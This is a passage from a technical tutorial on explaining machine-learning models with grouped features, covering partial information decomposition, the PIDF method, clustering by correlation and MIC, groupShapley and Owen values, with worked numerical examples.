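AND is a less clear case because its inputs can give the same information about the output. Y must be 0 if either X1 or X2 is 0, so when both are 0, knowing either one is enough to determine Y. Harder and colleagues call this mechanistic redundancy because it comes from how the inputs produce the output and doesn't require the inputs to be correlated.

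BROJA, a measure named after its five authors' initials, gives the higher value, and its justification is based on decisions. Someone betting on Y would do equally well with X1 or X2, since each coin has the same relationship to Y. Neither input therefore has unique information, so R = 0.311. BROJA also has the identity property, so it gives 0 shared bits when Y = (A, B). A person can therefore accept that independent inputs share information in AND without accepting MMI's answer for two separate coins.

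The betting argument has a drawback for near-copies, which are the most common redundant features in practice. Van Santen and colleagues consider a fair coin Y and two features that each match it 90% of the time, giving 0.531 bits each. If the features always make the same errors, they are exact copies and share all 0.531 bits. If their errors are independent, the two together give 0.742 bits. A bettor with only one feature does equally well in either case, so BROJA reports 0.531 shared bits in both and counts the remaining 0.211 bits in the independent case as synergy. For the independent case, the lowest possible R gives 0.320 shared bits, 0.211 bits unique to each feature and no synergy. That seems a more natural description of two thermometers with separate measurement errors, but the lowest R is 0 in the second dataset at the start of this section, even though both features contain A.

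Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, trace part of the dispute to how the output is labelled. The output (A, B) has four values, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which an analyst could just as well number 1 to 4. Seeing A = 0 then rules out 3 and 4, and seeing B = 0 rules out 2 and 4, so both rule out 4. Finn and Lizier use such overlaps to argue that independent inputs can share information even here. Rejecting their argument because the output "really" consists of two coins relies on how the data were generated, which cannot be inferred from the probabilities alone.

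### Three or more inputs

With three inputs, the same information can also be available either from one feature alone or from a combination of others. In the earlier example, where Y = a, b is an independent coin and c = a XOR b, the single bit belongs to the part "a alone, or b and c together". The number of such parts grows much faster than the number of equations. For n inputs there are 2ⁿ − 1 equations, while the number of parts is the nth Dedekind number minus 2 (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025, *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*).

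| Inputs | Equations | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 15 | 166 |
| 5 | 31 | 7,579 |

A larger problem is that reasonable requirements contradict each other. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent fair coins, X3 = X1 XOR X2, and Y = (X1, X2, X3). Each input gives 1 bit about Y, but Y has only 2 bits because any two of its components determine the third. If no part is negative, some pair of inputs must therefore share information. Yet every pair of inputs is independent, and Y is a relabelled version of any pair, so the identity property implies that no pair shares information.

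Rauh and colleagues found that three requirements for a measure of shared information contradict each other, and Matthias and colleagues strengthened the result. With three or more inputs, no measure can meet all three: its parts are never negative, relabeling doesn't change its values, and two independent inputs share zero information when the output is that pair of inputs. Any two of the requirements are compatible.

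Matthias and colleagues also prove a conflict that arises with only two inputs. Ordinary mutual information obeys a chain rule for outputs with two components: the information about the first, plus the information about the second given the first, equals the total. Let the inputs again be independent fair coins, and let Y consist of X1 and X1 XOR X2. The chain rule gives different amounts of shared information depending on which component comes first:

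1. Start with X1. The inputs share nothing about it, because X2 is independent of X1. Given X1, the input X1 has nothing further to add about the XOR, so the inputs share nothing there either. The total is 0.
2. Start with the XOR. Neither input alone is informative about it, so they share nothing. But for someone who knows the XOR, each input determines the other, so both reveal X1 completely. The total is 1 bit.

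The order of Y's components should not matter. A measure therefore cannot combine the chain rule, non-negative parts and independence from labels.

Liardi and colleagues checked 19 measures against about 20 proposed properties and found no consensus on which measure is best. BROJA satisfies the most properties, 16, but is defined only for two inputs. Only three measures, including MMI, keep every part non-negative for three or more inputs. All three assign shared information to two independent coins, A and B, when the output is the pair (A, B).

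*Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) draws the stronger conclusion that no decomposition built on Williams and Beer's scheme can be consistent for all subsets of more than three inputs. This impossibility must depend on further requirements, such as the identity property, because MMI satisfies the scheme's equations for any number of inputs. Choosing the lowest R everywhere is not a general solution either. Van Santen and colleagues found that in 21% to 100% of random distributions with three or four inputs, depending on the setting, the lowest R could not be chosen for all pairs at once without making some parts negative.

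### PIDF: comparing one feature with the rest

Explaining a model with dozens of features requires something simpler than thousands of disputed parts. Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021), in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*, reduced the problem to two inputs by treating one feature as the first and a set of other features as the second. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection*, built on this idea in a method called PIDF, which gives each feature three numbers. The first is I(Xᵢ;Y), the information in the feature alone. Feature-wise synergy (FWS) and feature-wise redundancy (FWR) use interaction information, where S is any set of the other features:

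II(Xᵢ;S;Y) = I(Xᵢ;Y|S) − I(Xᵢ;Y)

FWS(Xᵢ) = the largest value of II(Xᵢ;S;Y) over all sets S

FWR(Xᵢ) = FWS(Xᵢ) − II(Xᵢ;all other features;Y)

FWS is the most a feature can add to any set, minus what it gives alone. FWR is the most it can add to any set, minus what it adds to all the other features together. MinShap uses the smallest of these gains, while PIDF uses the largest. The table gives the three numbers for X1 in bits, calculated from the definitions.

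| Case | X1 alone | FWS | FWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = X2 = Y | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y = X1 XOR X2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y = X1 XOR X2, with a copy X3 = X1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y = X1 AND X2 | 0.311 | 0.189 | 0 |
| X1 = (A, B), X2 = (A, C), Y = (A, B XOR C) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The third case motivated the definitions. Comparing X1 with all the other features at once gives an interaction information of 0, because its synergy with X2 cancels its redundancy with X3. Taking the maximum over sets recovers the synergy, since one of the sets contains X2 without X3. But this works only when X1 is synergistic with one feature and redundant with another. In the last case, X1 has both relationships with X2, and PIDF reports neither. With only two features, the redundancy PIDF reports is always the lowest R that the three equations allow, so its answer for AND matches one side of the dispute but does not resolve it.

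### How PIDF finds the partners

Searching every set of partners would mean 2ᵈ⁻¹ sets for each of d features. PIDF instead starts with all the other features and removes the redundant ones. Westphal and colleagues illustrate this with two coins X1 and X2, copies X3 = X1 and X4 = X2, and Y = X1 + X2. A full decomposition would have 166 parts. For X1, the procedure is:

1. Rank the other features by their mutual information with X1. The copy X3 comes first with 1 bit, and X2 and X4 have 0.
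2. Check whether removing X3 lets X1 add more. With all three others present, X1 adds nothing, and without X3 it adds 1 bit. PIDF therefore removes X3 and records 1 bit of redundancy.
3. Do the same for X2 and X4. Removing one of them makes no difference while the other remains, so at least one stays.
4. Compare what X1 adds to the remaining set, 1 bit, with the 0.5 bits it gives alone. The difference of 0.5 bits is its synergy.

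The paper lists 0.58 bits alone and 0.42 bits of synergy because it takes the entropy of Y to be 1.58 bits, which would be correct if the three sums were equally likely. With fair coins, a sum of 1 is twice as likely as 0 or 2, so the entropy is 1.5 bits.

To select features, PIDF first keeps every feature that adds something to all the others. It then considers the rest, starting with those that can add the most to some set, and skips any feature that has mutual information with one it has already kept. In the example, this keeps one feature from each pair of copies instead of deleting both.

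On real data, PIDF must estimate each mutual information value. It trains a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 50 units, to give high scores to real pairings of features and output and low scores to shuffled ones. The gap between the two sets of scores provides the estimate. PIDF repeats each estimate five times and treats a feature as redundant only with 95% certainty. The computation required grows with the square of the number of features, which Westphal and colleagues name as the main limitation. For very large datasets, they suggest comparing sets of features in a hierarchy.

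The shortcut also relies on the assumption that features never combine synergistically to reproduce another feature. The example with Y = a and c = a XOR b violates this assumption. Each of the three features can add 1 bit of information about Y to some set, but none adds anything to the other two. Every pair is independent, so the selection step finds no overlap and, following the published procedure, keeps all three features, although a alone would be enough.

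### What the experiments found

Westphal and colleagues tested PIDF on eight artificial datasets, three of their own design, for which the best set of features is known. PIDF selected the right set in all eight. The method of Wollstadt and colleagues, which adds features one at a time, did so in five. It selected nothing in the other three, where no feature is informative on its own. TERC, an earlier method by Westphal and colleagues, selected the right set in seven. In the eighth, one feature carried the same information as two others together, and TERC kept the two. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy, was right in three.

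In one dataset, the output is X0 + 2X1, where X0 and X1 are coin flips and X2 is a copy of X1. Each feature alone gives 1 bit of information about the output, and a rival method that scores features by the largest contribution they can make ranks all three equally. PIDF distinguishes them by reporting 1 bit of redundancy for X1 and X2 and none for X0. It also shows that X1 and X2 are redundant with each other.

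The results on real data are harder to judge because nobody knows the correct answer. According to PIDF, longitude and latitude in the California housing data predict prices poorly alone but well together, and distance from the ocean is redundant only with longitude. PIDF was also applied to ten genes linked to breast cancer, using gene-expression data from patients with and without the disease, and it showed CDK6 acting in synergy with several of the others. Westphal and colleagues explain this by CDK6's role in regulating other genes. In healthy cells its activity tracks theirs, while in cancer cells it becomes overactive, so a prediction needs the activity levels of both CDK6 and the genes it regulates. This explanation fits the known biology, but the study did not test it in cells.

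## Forming groups from the data before explaining the model

PIDF becomes slow on datasets with many features because it compares each feature with sets of the others. A faster approach is to fix the groups once, before explaining any prediction, and then treat each group as a single unit. The groups usually form a partition, so every feature belongs to exactly one group. An analyst can choose them by what the features mean or by how strongly the features depend on each other in the data. Jullum and colleagues propose both strategies. They see no single best way to form the groups, and suggest that explaining the same prediction with several groupings may help.

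### Groups from domain knowledge

For a model that predicts house prices, Jullum and colleagues group floor area, number of rooms and year of construction as attributes of the house, and the distances to shops, public transport and gyms as its locality. Biologists can group genes by pathway using published lists, and engineers can group readings by the instrument that produced them. To define groups in *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, the user only has to list the names of the features in each group.

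Domain knowledge is especially useful when several columns describe one fact. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) joins a clinical model's separate inputs for "smoker", "former smoker" and "current smoker" into one factor, and its four inputs for different types of radiotherapy into another factor for technique. Clinicians may want these broad factors, while an engineer debugging the model may prefer finer ones.

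The best grouping also depends on the question the explanation should answer. *ShaTS* (2025), a method for explaining alarms from industrial sensors, offers three groupings. Grouping all readings from one instant shows when something went wrong, grouping one sensor's readings over time shows which sensor mattered, and grouping the sensors of one functional unit shows which part of the plant was involved.

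Groups like these have names that people understand, and they stay the same when the data change. But features in the same group do not always carry overlapping information. Floor area and year of construction may be unrelated, while floor area is probably correlated with the price at the last sale, which Jullum and colleagues put in a different group. The credit for a large house would then still be split between two groups.

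### Clustering features step by step

Hierarchical clustering forms groups from the data. It needs a dissimilarity, a number that is small for features that belong together. A common choice uses the Pearson correlation r, which measures how closely two features follow a straight line:

d(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = 1 − |r(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)|

The dissimilarity is 0 for a perfect line and 1 for no linear relationship. Because of the absolute value, features that move in exactly opposite directions count as identical. The procedure then has four steps:

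1. Start with each feature in its own cluster.
2. Merge the two clusters with the smallest dissimilarity.
3. Repeat until one cluster contains every feature, and draw the merges as a tree (a dendrogram) in which the height of each join is the dissimilarity at which it happened.
4. Cut the tree at a threshold. Features that joined below the threshold form a group.

Step 2 requires a rule, called the linkage, for measuring the dissimilarity between clusters with several members. Single linkage uses the closest pair of features, complete linkage the most distant pair, and average linkage the mean over all pairs. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 between features a and b, 0.8 between b and c, and 0.6 between a and c. Every rule first merges a and b at a height of 0.1, but the height at which c joins them depends on the linkage.

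| Linkage | Height at which c joins | Groups at threshold 0.25 | Groups at threshold 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.2 | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} |
| Average | 0.3 | {a, b}, {c} | {a, b, c} |
| Complete | 0.4 | {a, b}, {c} | {a, b}, {c} |

Single linkage can build long chains of features whose ends have little in common. Complete linkage prevents this because the distance between every pair of features in a group must be below the threshold.

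In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) used complete linkage to group the 28 features of a model that predicts mortgage defaults. The features summarise a year of daily bank data, for example as the mean or maximum of an account balance. The study used Kendall's τ instead of Pearson correlation. Kendall's τ depends only on how two features rank the customers, so the relationship need not be linear. A formula that penalises large numbers of clusters gave 12 groups when its tuning parameter was set to 0.1 instead of the usual 1. One group contained the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the number of daily transactions. Another contained only the relative variability of the checking balance, which grouping by account would have put with the other summaries of that balance.

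Aas and colleagues call their choices "not canonical in any sense". But they advise clustering the features once for all customers, because the explanations would be hard to compare if each customer had different groups.

### The maximal information coefficient

Correlation misses many nonlinear relationships. If X is uniform between −1 and 1 and Y = X², then X determines Y, but their correlation is 0. Kendall's τ is also 0, because Y falls as often as it rises as X increases. Mutual information detects the relationship but has no upper limit for continuous features, so "1 minus mutual information" would not work as a dissimilarity.

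The maximal information coefficient (MIC), which Reshef and colleagues introduced in 2011, rescales mutual information to lie between 0 and 1. Imagine a scatter plot of two features with a grid of k columns and ℓ rows drawn over it. The lines can be unevenly spaced. Each point now has a column number and a row number, and these have a mutual information that is easy to calculate. Reshef, Reshef and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring dependence powerfully and equitably*, define the coefficient as

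MIC(X, Y) = the largest value of I(column; row) / log₂ min(k, ℓ) over all grids

The denominator is the highest mutual information possible on a grid of that size. Without it, finer grids would always look at least as good as coarse ones. For the parabola, a grid with two rows and three columns is enough, with the horizontal line at Y = 0.25 and the vertical lines at X = −0.5 and X = 0.5. Half the points are in each row, and the column always determines the row, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The denominator is log₂ 2 = 1, so the MIC is 1.

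With a finite sample, the grid also needs a size limit. If every point had its own row and its own column, the column would determine the row in any dataset, and even independent features would get a MIC of 1. The usual limit is n^α cells for n data points, with α between 0.5 and 0.8. For 1,000 points and α = 0.6, that allows 63 cells. No fast algorithm is known for the exact 2011 statistic, so Reshef and colleagues proposed a variant, MICₑ. It spaces the lines on the more finely divided axis so that each strip holds the same number of points, and optimises only the lines on the other axis. The estimate still converges to the true MIC as the sample grows.

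Reshef and colleagues designed MIC to be equitable, meaning that equally noisy relationships get similar scores whatever their shape. This matters for clustering because one threshold applies to lines, parabolas and waves. Kinney and Atwal (2013), in *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient*, proved that no useful measure can satisfy the original definition exactly. They proposed another definition, which mutual information satisfies and MIC does not. The 2015 paper measures how equitable a method is and reports that MICₑ did better than other available methods in simulations. A given threshold therefore corresponds only roughly to a given amount of noise.

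A high MIC also does not mean that two features can replace each other. In the earlier case where X1 records the coins A and B and X2 records only A, the MIC is 1 although X2 lacks B, because the features share 1 bit, the maximum for a grid with two rows. Similarly, in the parabola, Y does not determine whether X is positive or negative.

### Seven variables in three groups

Miroshnikov and colleagues use 1 − MIC as the dissimilarity, with average linkage. They illustrate the benefit with seven simulated variables:

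| Variable | How it is generated | Built-in group |
|---|---|---|
| X0 | Uniform between −4π and 4π | First |
| X1 | X0² plus noise | First |
| X2 | sin(X0) plus noise | First |
| X3 | 0.5 × X0 plus noise | First |
| X4 | Uniform between 0 and 10 | Second |
| X5 | 2 cos θ plus noise, with θ a random angle | Third |
| X6 | 2 sin θ plus noise, with the same θ | Third |

Cutting the MIC tree at 0.7 gives {X0, X1, X2, X3}, {X4} and {X5, X6}, which are the built-in groups. With 1 − |r| and the same threshold, only X0 and X3 form a group, and the other five variables stay separate.

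The difference comes from the correlations. X3 is almost a straight-line function of X0, with a correlation of about 0.99. X1 is a parabola in X0, so its correlation with X0 is 0. X2 completes four full waves over the range of X0, so their correlation is only about −0.2. X5 and X6 lie on a noisy circle and are also uncorrelated, although knowing one narrows the other to two small ranges.

The example shows that correlation can miss strong dependence, but it favours MIC. The relationships are strong, the scatter plots show 10,000 samples, and Miroshnikov and colleagues chose the threshold while looking at the tree. The tree based on MIC does have one practical advantage on any dataset, because replacing a positive feature such as income with its logarithm can change a Pearson correlation but not MIC.

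### Where clustering goes wrong

A tree built from pairwise dissimilarities misses dependence that appears only among three or more features. In the earlier example, where a and b are coin flips and c = a XOR b, all the pairwise dissimilarities are 1.

A more common case, mentioned earlier, is a colour encoded as yes-or-no features, where any one feature can be worked out from the others. With ten equally frequent colours, any two features have a correlation of only −0.11 and a MIC of 0.016, so neither tree would join them at a threshold of 0.7. An analyst who knows that the ten features come from one column would group them.

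The variance inflation factor (VIF) can find some of these groups. A feature's VIF is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the feature's variance that a linear regression on all the other features explains. The VIF is infinite for each of the ten colour features, but only 1, the lowest possible value, for the XOR coins because their relationship is not linear.

**Noise in small samples.** With 1,000 independent, normally distributed features and 100 samples, nearly 20 of the 499,500 pairs would have a correlation above 0.4 in absolute value by chance. *Comment on "Detecting Novel Associations In Large Data Sets"* (Simon and Tibshirani, 2014) found in simulations that MIC often missed real relationships, including linear ones, that simpler measures detected. Reshef and colleagues now recommend a related statistic for deciding whether a dependence exists and MICₑ for ranking those found.

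Missing weak relationships may do little harm to clustering, which relies on strong ones. Inflated values for unrelated features are more serious because they can create false groups. *A New Algorithm to Optimize Maximal Information Coefficient* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) reduced this inflation by using a significance test to decide when to stop refining the grid.

The dissimilarities depend only on the features, not on the model, so clustering can group features that the model uses in opposite ways. Suppose a lender's model computes income minus spending, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. Clustering puts them in one group. For an applicant whose income and spending are both 1 unit above average, the group gets a score of 0, which hides a large positive effect from income and an equally large negative effect from spending.

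One alternative is to cluster the features by what the model has learned about them. *Data-Driven Discovery of Feature Groups in Clinical Time Series* (2025) does this using the weights a neural network gives to each feature. It also allows soft membership, so a feature can belong partly to several groups. For example, a gene that reflects both a disease and the patient's age could belong partly to a group for each.

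### How automatic groupings compare in tests

In *GroupSegment-SHAP*, Kim and Park (2026) tested different groupings on neural networks that make predictions from time series. Their own method measures dependence between features with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which checks whether observations that are similar in one feature are also similar in another. Like MIC, HSIC can detect curved relationships. To test an explanation, Kim and Park replaced the highest-scoring inputs with average values and measured how much the prediction error grew. The table shows this growth relative to the growth for explanations without feature groups, so values above 1 mean that grouping helped.

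| Dataset | HSIC groups | Pearson groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone motion sensors | 1.57 | 1.32 | 0.82 |
| Electricity transformer | 1.28 | 1.09 | 0.73 |
| Heart recordings | 1.16 | 1.08 | 0.79 |
| S&P 500 share index | 1.44 | 1.08 | 0.75 |

The random groupings had as many groups as the HSIC ones but did worse than no grouping, so the benefit comes from which features are grouped together, not just from having fewer units to score. The HSIC groups were not always sensible, though. For the share index, the method grouped the day's opening, lowest and closing prices but left the highest price on its own, although all four are close on most days.

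Dependence can also change over time. In a simulation where it did, recomputing the groups for each time segment raised the overlap with the true pattern from 0.531 to 0.545. That gain is small compared with the variation between runs, and the calculation took 1.7 times as long.

In *Coalitional Strategies for Efficient Individual Prediction Explanation*, Ferrettini, Escriva and colleagues (2021) instead used groups to speed up the calculation of single-feature Shapley values, by considering only combinations of features within a group. They compared several grouping methods on 243 datasets with at most nine features, where they could also calculate the exact values. Some methods grouped correlated features, and "reverse" versions grouped features with little correlation.

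Reverse VIF was the most accurate of the practical methods but also the slowest. Grouping by principal component analysis, which combines correlated features into new variables, was the fastest and least accurate. Rank correlation, in both its normal and reverse forms, gave the best balance of speed and accuracy. A method that formed groups by shuffling inputs and observing how the model's predictions changed usually took longer than the exact calculation.

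These results do not show that uncorrelated features make better units of explanation. Reverse VIF produced the largest groups and so left out the fewest combinations, and the target was the single-feature scores, which split the credit among copies. The study also shows that a threshold chosen for one method is hard to transfer to another. On one dataset with seven features, keeping a quarter of all combinations required a threshold of about 0.08 for reverse VIF and 0.42 for rank correlation.

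Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, compared feature groups based on domain knowledge with groups found by clustering. For six combinations of essay prompt and writing skill, they trained language models to grade school essays and tried to reproduce the grades from 61 measurable features, such as sentence length and vocabulary. Six groups chosen from writing theory explained 33% to 57% of the variation in the models' grades, and clusters based on 1 − |r| explained 26% to 55%. Factor analysis, which builds weighted combinations of the features, explained 43% to 86%. A random forest with all the individual features explained 81% to 95%.

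Grouping alone does not account for the gap, because the random forest could also fit curves and interactions, while the other three approaches used linear regression. Another likely cause is that Hemenway and Wolfe replaced each theory-based group or cluster with the plain average of its features. Clustering by 1 − |r| puts a reading-ease score together with a grade-level score, and because the first falls and the second rises as text gets harder, averaging them largely cancels them out. Scoring a group as a unit does not require averaging, because the model still receives every feature separately.

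## Shapley values for groups of features

The players in a Shapley value can be groups of features as well as single features. The analyst first divides the features into groups, and all the features in a group are then revealed together. Jullum and colleagues call this method groupShapley.

### The formula and its cost

Suppose the d features form m groups, S₁ to Sₘ. The score of group Sⱼ is

φ(Sⱼ) = Σ [ |T|! (m − |T| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(T ∪ Sⱼ) − v(T) ], summed over all collections T of the other groups

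Here |T| is the number of groups in T, not the number of features, and v(T) is the model's output when every feature in those groups is visible. Game theorists call a game with groups as players a quotient game. GroupShapley is the ordinary Shapley value of this game, so it has the usual Shapley properties, with groups in place of features.

Sorting d features into m groups reduces the number of terms in the Shapley formula from 2ᵈ⁻¹ to 2ᵐ⁻¹. With 50 features in 5 groups, the number falls from about 560 trillion to 16. Each term is no easier to compute, though. Under conditional removal, the analyst still has to model how the hidden features depend on the visible ones.

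Jullum and colleagues tried the method on a random forest that predicts car insurance claims from 23 features. They grouped the features into personal information, track record and details of the car. The average predicted probability of a claim was 0.273. For a father of two with a revoked licence and ten points on his driving record, the track record raised the prediction considerably. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, personal information lowered the prediction, while the track record and, to a lesser extent, the car raised it.

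Even the shorter formula can be hard to compute for gene data. In *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas explained a model that detects inflammatory bowel disease from gene activity. They started with 22,283 genes and used published gene sets as groups. The model relied on genes from 23 of these sets, which can be combined in about 8.4 million ways, so they sampled 5,000 combinations and accepted some error.

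### Adding up single-feature scores instead

An analyst could also score every feature separately and add up the scores within each group. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, took this approach with neural networks that predict Alzheimer's disease and the stage of breast tumours from gene activity. Their rule adds up the scores of the genes in each pathway and then corrects for genes that belong to several pathways, whereas GroupShapley needs groups that do not overlap. Summing can give different results from GroupShapley. It lets the analyst try a new grouping without recomputing the feature scores, but it requires a score for every feature, and calculating those scores takes most of the computation.

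In the earlier example, h = 2 × x1 × x3 and x2 is an exact copy of x1. At an input where all three features equal 1, the output under conditional removal stays at 0 until x3 and at least one of x1 and x2 are visible. It then jumps to 2, and the feature that completes the combination gets the credit.

| Order of appearance | Feature that adds 2 |
|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | x3 |
| x2, x1, x3 | x3 |
| x1, x3, x2 | x3 |
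| x2, x3, x1 | x3 |
| x3, x1, x2 | x1 |
| x3, x2, x1 | x2 |

Averaging over the six orders gives the scores reported earlier, 4/3 for x3 and 1/3 for each copy, so the copies' scores add up to 2/3. When the two copies join as a unit, only two orders remain, and the pair and x3 each come last in one of them. GroupShapley therefore gives each a score of 1.

More copies widen the gap. With n copies, x3 gets the credit unless it comes first, which happens in one out of every n + 1 orders, so the copies' scores add up to 2/(n + 1). Ten copies together score 0.18 and x3 scores 1.82, while groupShapley still gives 1 to the group of copies and 1 to x3. Adding up the copies' scores gave the full credit in the earlier ten-copy example, where the model was a plain sum, but it doesn't here.

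Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the summed scores, which take longer to compute and are not, in general, Shapley values of the game between groups. This is convincing for copies, because duplicating a column should not weaken the information in it. The choice is less clear when the features in a group carry different information. Suppose a model multiplies three independent features with mean 0, two of which form a group. When all three features equal 1, the group gets 2/3 of the output by summing and 1/2 from groupShapley. An analyst could defend either dividing the output among the three features, as summing does, or dividing it between the group and the remaining feature, as groupShapley does.

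### When the two methods agree

Jullum and colleagues prove that the methods give identical scores under two conditions. The model must be a sum of parts that each use one group,

f(x) = f₁(features in S₁) + … + fₘ(features in Sₘ)

and the groups must be independent of each other. Features within a group may depend on each other and interact in any way. The score of group Sⱼ is then the value of its part fⱼ at the input minus the average value of fⱼ.

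The proof uses the fact that, under these conditions, revealing a feature changes only the expected value of its own group's part, fⱼ. The feature's contribution therefore depends only on which members of its group are already revealed. A random order of all the features also puts the members of each group in random order, so each feature's score equals its Shapley value in a game played on fⱼ alone. The scores in a group add up to fⱼ minus its average, which is also what the group adds when it joins as a unit, regardless of when it joins.

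Because real data rarely meet the two conditions, Jullum and colleagues ran simulations that violated them. They drew 10 normally distributed features with correlations from 0 to 0.9 and arranged them either in three groups (two of four features and one of two) or in five pairs. The models were either linear or sums of cosines of the features. Each type had versions without interactions, with interactions within groups, and with interactions between groups. They measured the average absolute difference between the two kinds of group score over 100 test inputs.

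For the linear models, the difference grew with the correlation between features, and it was larger with three groups than with five. Products of features from different groups did not increase the difference. In another test, the correlation inside groups stayed at 0.87 while the correlation between groups varied. The difference was small when the correlation between groups was small, so strong dependence inside a group does not by itself make the difference large.

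Even for an additive model, dependence between groups can make a group's GroupShapley value differ from the sum of its features' Shapley values. Suppose three features are exact copies that carry 1 unit of output under conditional removal, and the analyst puts two of them in one group and the third in another. Each copy has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the sum for the pair is 2/3, but GroupShapley gives each group 1/2.

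For the cosine model with curved interactions between groups, Jullum and colleagues report a large difference between the two methods even at zero correlation, which is hard to explain. Every interaction in that model involves two features from different groups. When features are independent, both methods divide a two-feature interaction in the same way, whatever its shape, so an exact calculation would show no difference. The team estimated the outputs from 1,000 random draws, so estimation error or a fault in the code is a more likely cause than the methods' definitions. Interactions among three or more features can make the methods differ without any correlation, as in the three-feature product above.

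### Why group scores are more stable

Miroshnikov and colleagues studied how much an explanation can change when the model changes only slightly. They measure the distance between two models by the root mean square difference between their predictions on real data. For conditional Shapley values, they prove that

distance between the explanations ≤ distance between the models

where the first distance combines the differences in all the feature scores. Two models that agree on all real data therefore have the same conditional scores.

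Marginal scores have no such limit when features depend strongly on each other. In one of the paper's examples, x1 and x2 measure the same quantity, which has a standard deviation of 1, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.01. The predictions of the model 10 × (x1 − x2) are therefore close to zero, with a root mean square of 0.14. At x1 = 1.00 and x2 = 0.99, the model predicts 0.1. The marginal scores are 10 for x1 and −9.9 for x2, while the pair scored as a unit gets 0.1. A model that always predicts 0 would make almost the same predictions on the data but would give both features a score of 0.

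Ordinary training produces milder versions of this problem. Miroshnikov and colleagues simulated an output equal to 3 × x2 × x3 plus a little noise, with x1 a near-copy of x2. They trained two kinds of boosted trees on the same 25,000 samples. The two models' predictions differed by about 0.09, their marginal scores for x1 and x2 by 0.18 and 0.19, and their scores for the pair by 0.05. They then trained five models on data with different amounts of noise in the features and compared each with the true function. The error in the marginal score of x1 ranged from 0.07 to 0.67, while the error in the pair's score stayed between 0.03 and 0.04.

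The theory explains this stability when the groups are independent. GroupShapley hides only whole groups, so the visible features contain no information about the hidden ones, and the two removal rules give the same group scores. The same limit therefore applies to marginal and conditional group scores, even if the model has interactions between groups. Summed scores can differ between the two rules. In the model h, for example, the summed score of the two copies is 1 under marginal removal and 2/3 under conditional removal.

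Grouping also prevents a loss of signal that affects conditional scores. If all n features are near-copies of one quantity, each gets about 1/n of the difference between the prediction and its average. The length of the list of scores, treated as a vector, is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(n × (1/n)²) = 1/√n

The vector is therefore shorter than the model's signal by a factor of √n. In the earlier example, ten copies scored 0.2 each, so the vector's length is 0.63, although the scores add up to 2. Miroshnikov and colleagues find the same factor for a model that multiplies n independent features, so shrinkage does not prove that features repeat each other.

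They also show how this affects rankings in a model that predicts credit card defaults from 20 features. The customer's credit limit ranked above each of the six monthly bill amounts but below the six as a group.

### Groups that are only weakly independent

Real groups are rarely independent, but the stability limit for conditional group scores still holds. For marginal group scores, Miroshnikov and colleagues prove a weaker limit that also depends on how the models behave on artificial inputs. Each of these inputs combines some groups from one row of data with the remaining groups from another, keeping the features within each group together. Merging dependent groups removes more of the unrealistic combinations.

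The result does not give the size of the gap between the marginal and conditional scores, but the gap is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose each of two groups contains one normally distributed feature with mean 0 and variance 1, the two features have correlation ρ, and the model outputs their sum. If the features equal 1 and −1, the marginal scores are 1 and −1, while the conditional scores are 1 + ρ and −(1 + ρ). A correlation of 0.1 changes the scores by 10%, and a correlation of 0.9 nearly doubles them.

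On the credit card data, Miroshnikov and colleagues compared two models using 15, 12, 10 and 6 groups. With every grouping, the models' group scores differed less in total than their single-feature scores did. With 6 groups, the total difference fell to about the size of the difference between the models' predictions. The explanations were less detailed at that level of stability, because reaching it meant reducing 20 features to 6 groups.

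Jullum and colleagues prefer to group features by meaning. Such groups can depend strongly on each other, and the two removal rules may then give quite different scores. An analyst who uses these groups should state which rule produced the scores.

### The Owen value divides a group's score

A group score does not show how much each member contributed. The Owen value, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, divides the group's score among its members. It averages what a feature adds over random orders, like the Shapley value, but uses only orders in which the members of each group appear one after another. For a feature i in a group of s features,

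Owᵢ = Σ Σ [ r! (m − r − 1)! / m! ] × [ t! (s − t − 1)! / s! ] × [ v(Q ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ T) ]

The first sum runs over all collections of r other groups, and Q is the set of all features in those groups. The second sum runs over all sets T of t other members of i's own group. The two fractions are the probabilities that exactly these groups and exactly these members, respectively, come before i.

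For a group of two copies, x1 and x2, and an independent feature x3, the rule allows four of the six orders, excluding the two in which x3 comes between the copies. In the model h with conditional removal, x3 adds the 2 in both orders where it comes last. When x3 comes first, the first copy to appear adds the 2. The Owen values are therefore 1/2, 1/2 and 1. The table compares them with ordinary Shapley values at an input of ones.

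| Model and removal rule | Shapley values of x1, x2, x3 | Owen values of x1, x2, x3 | Group scores of the pair and x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 2x1 + x3, marginal | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 1 |
| f = 2x1 + x3, conditional | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| h = 2 × x1 × x3, marginal | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| h = 2 × x1 × x3, conditional | 1/3, 1/3, 4/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1, 1 |

The Owen values of a group's members always add up to the group's groupShapley score. Miroshnikov and colleagues call this the quotient game property. Ordinary Shapley values lack it, as the last row shows.

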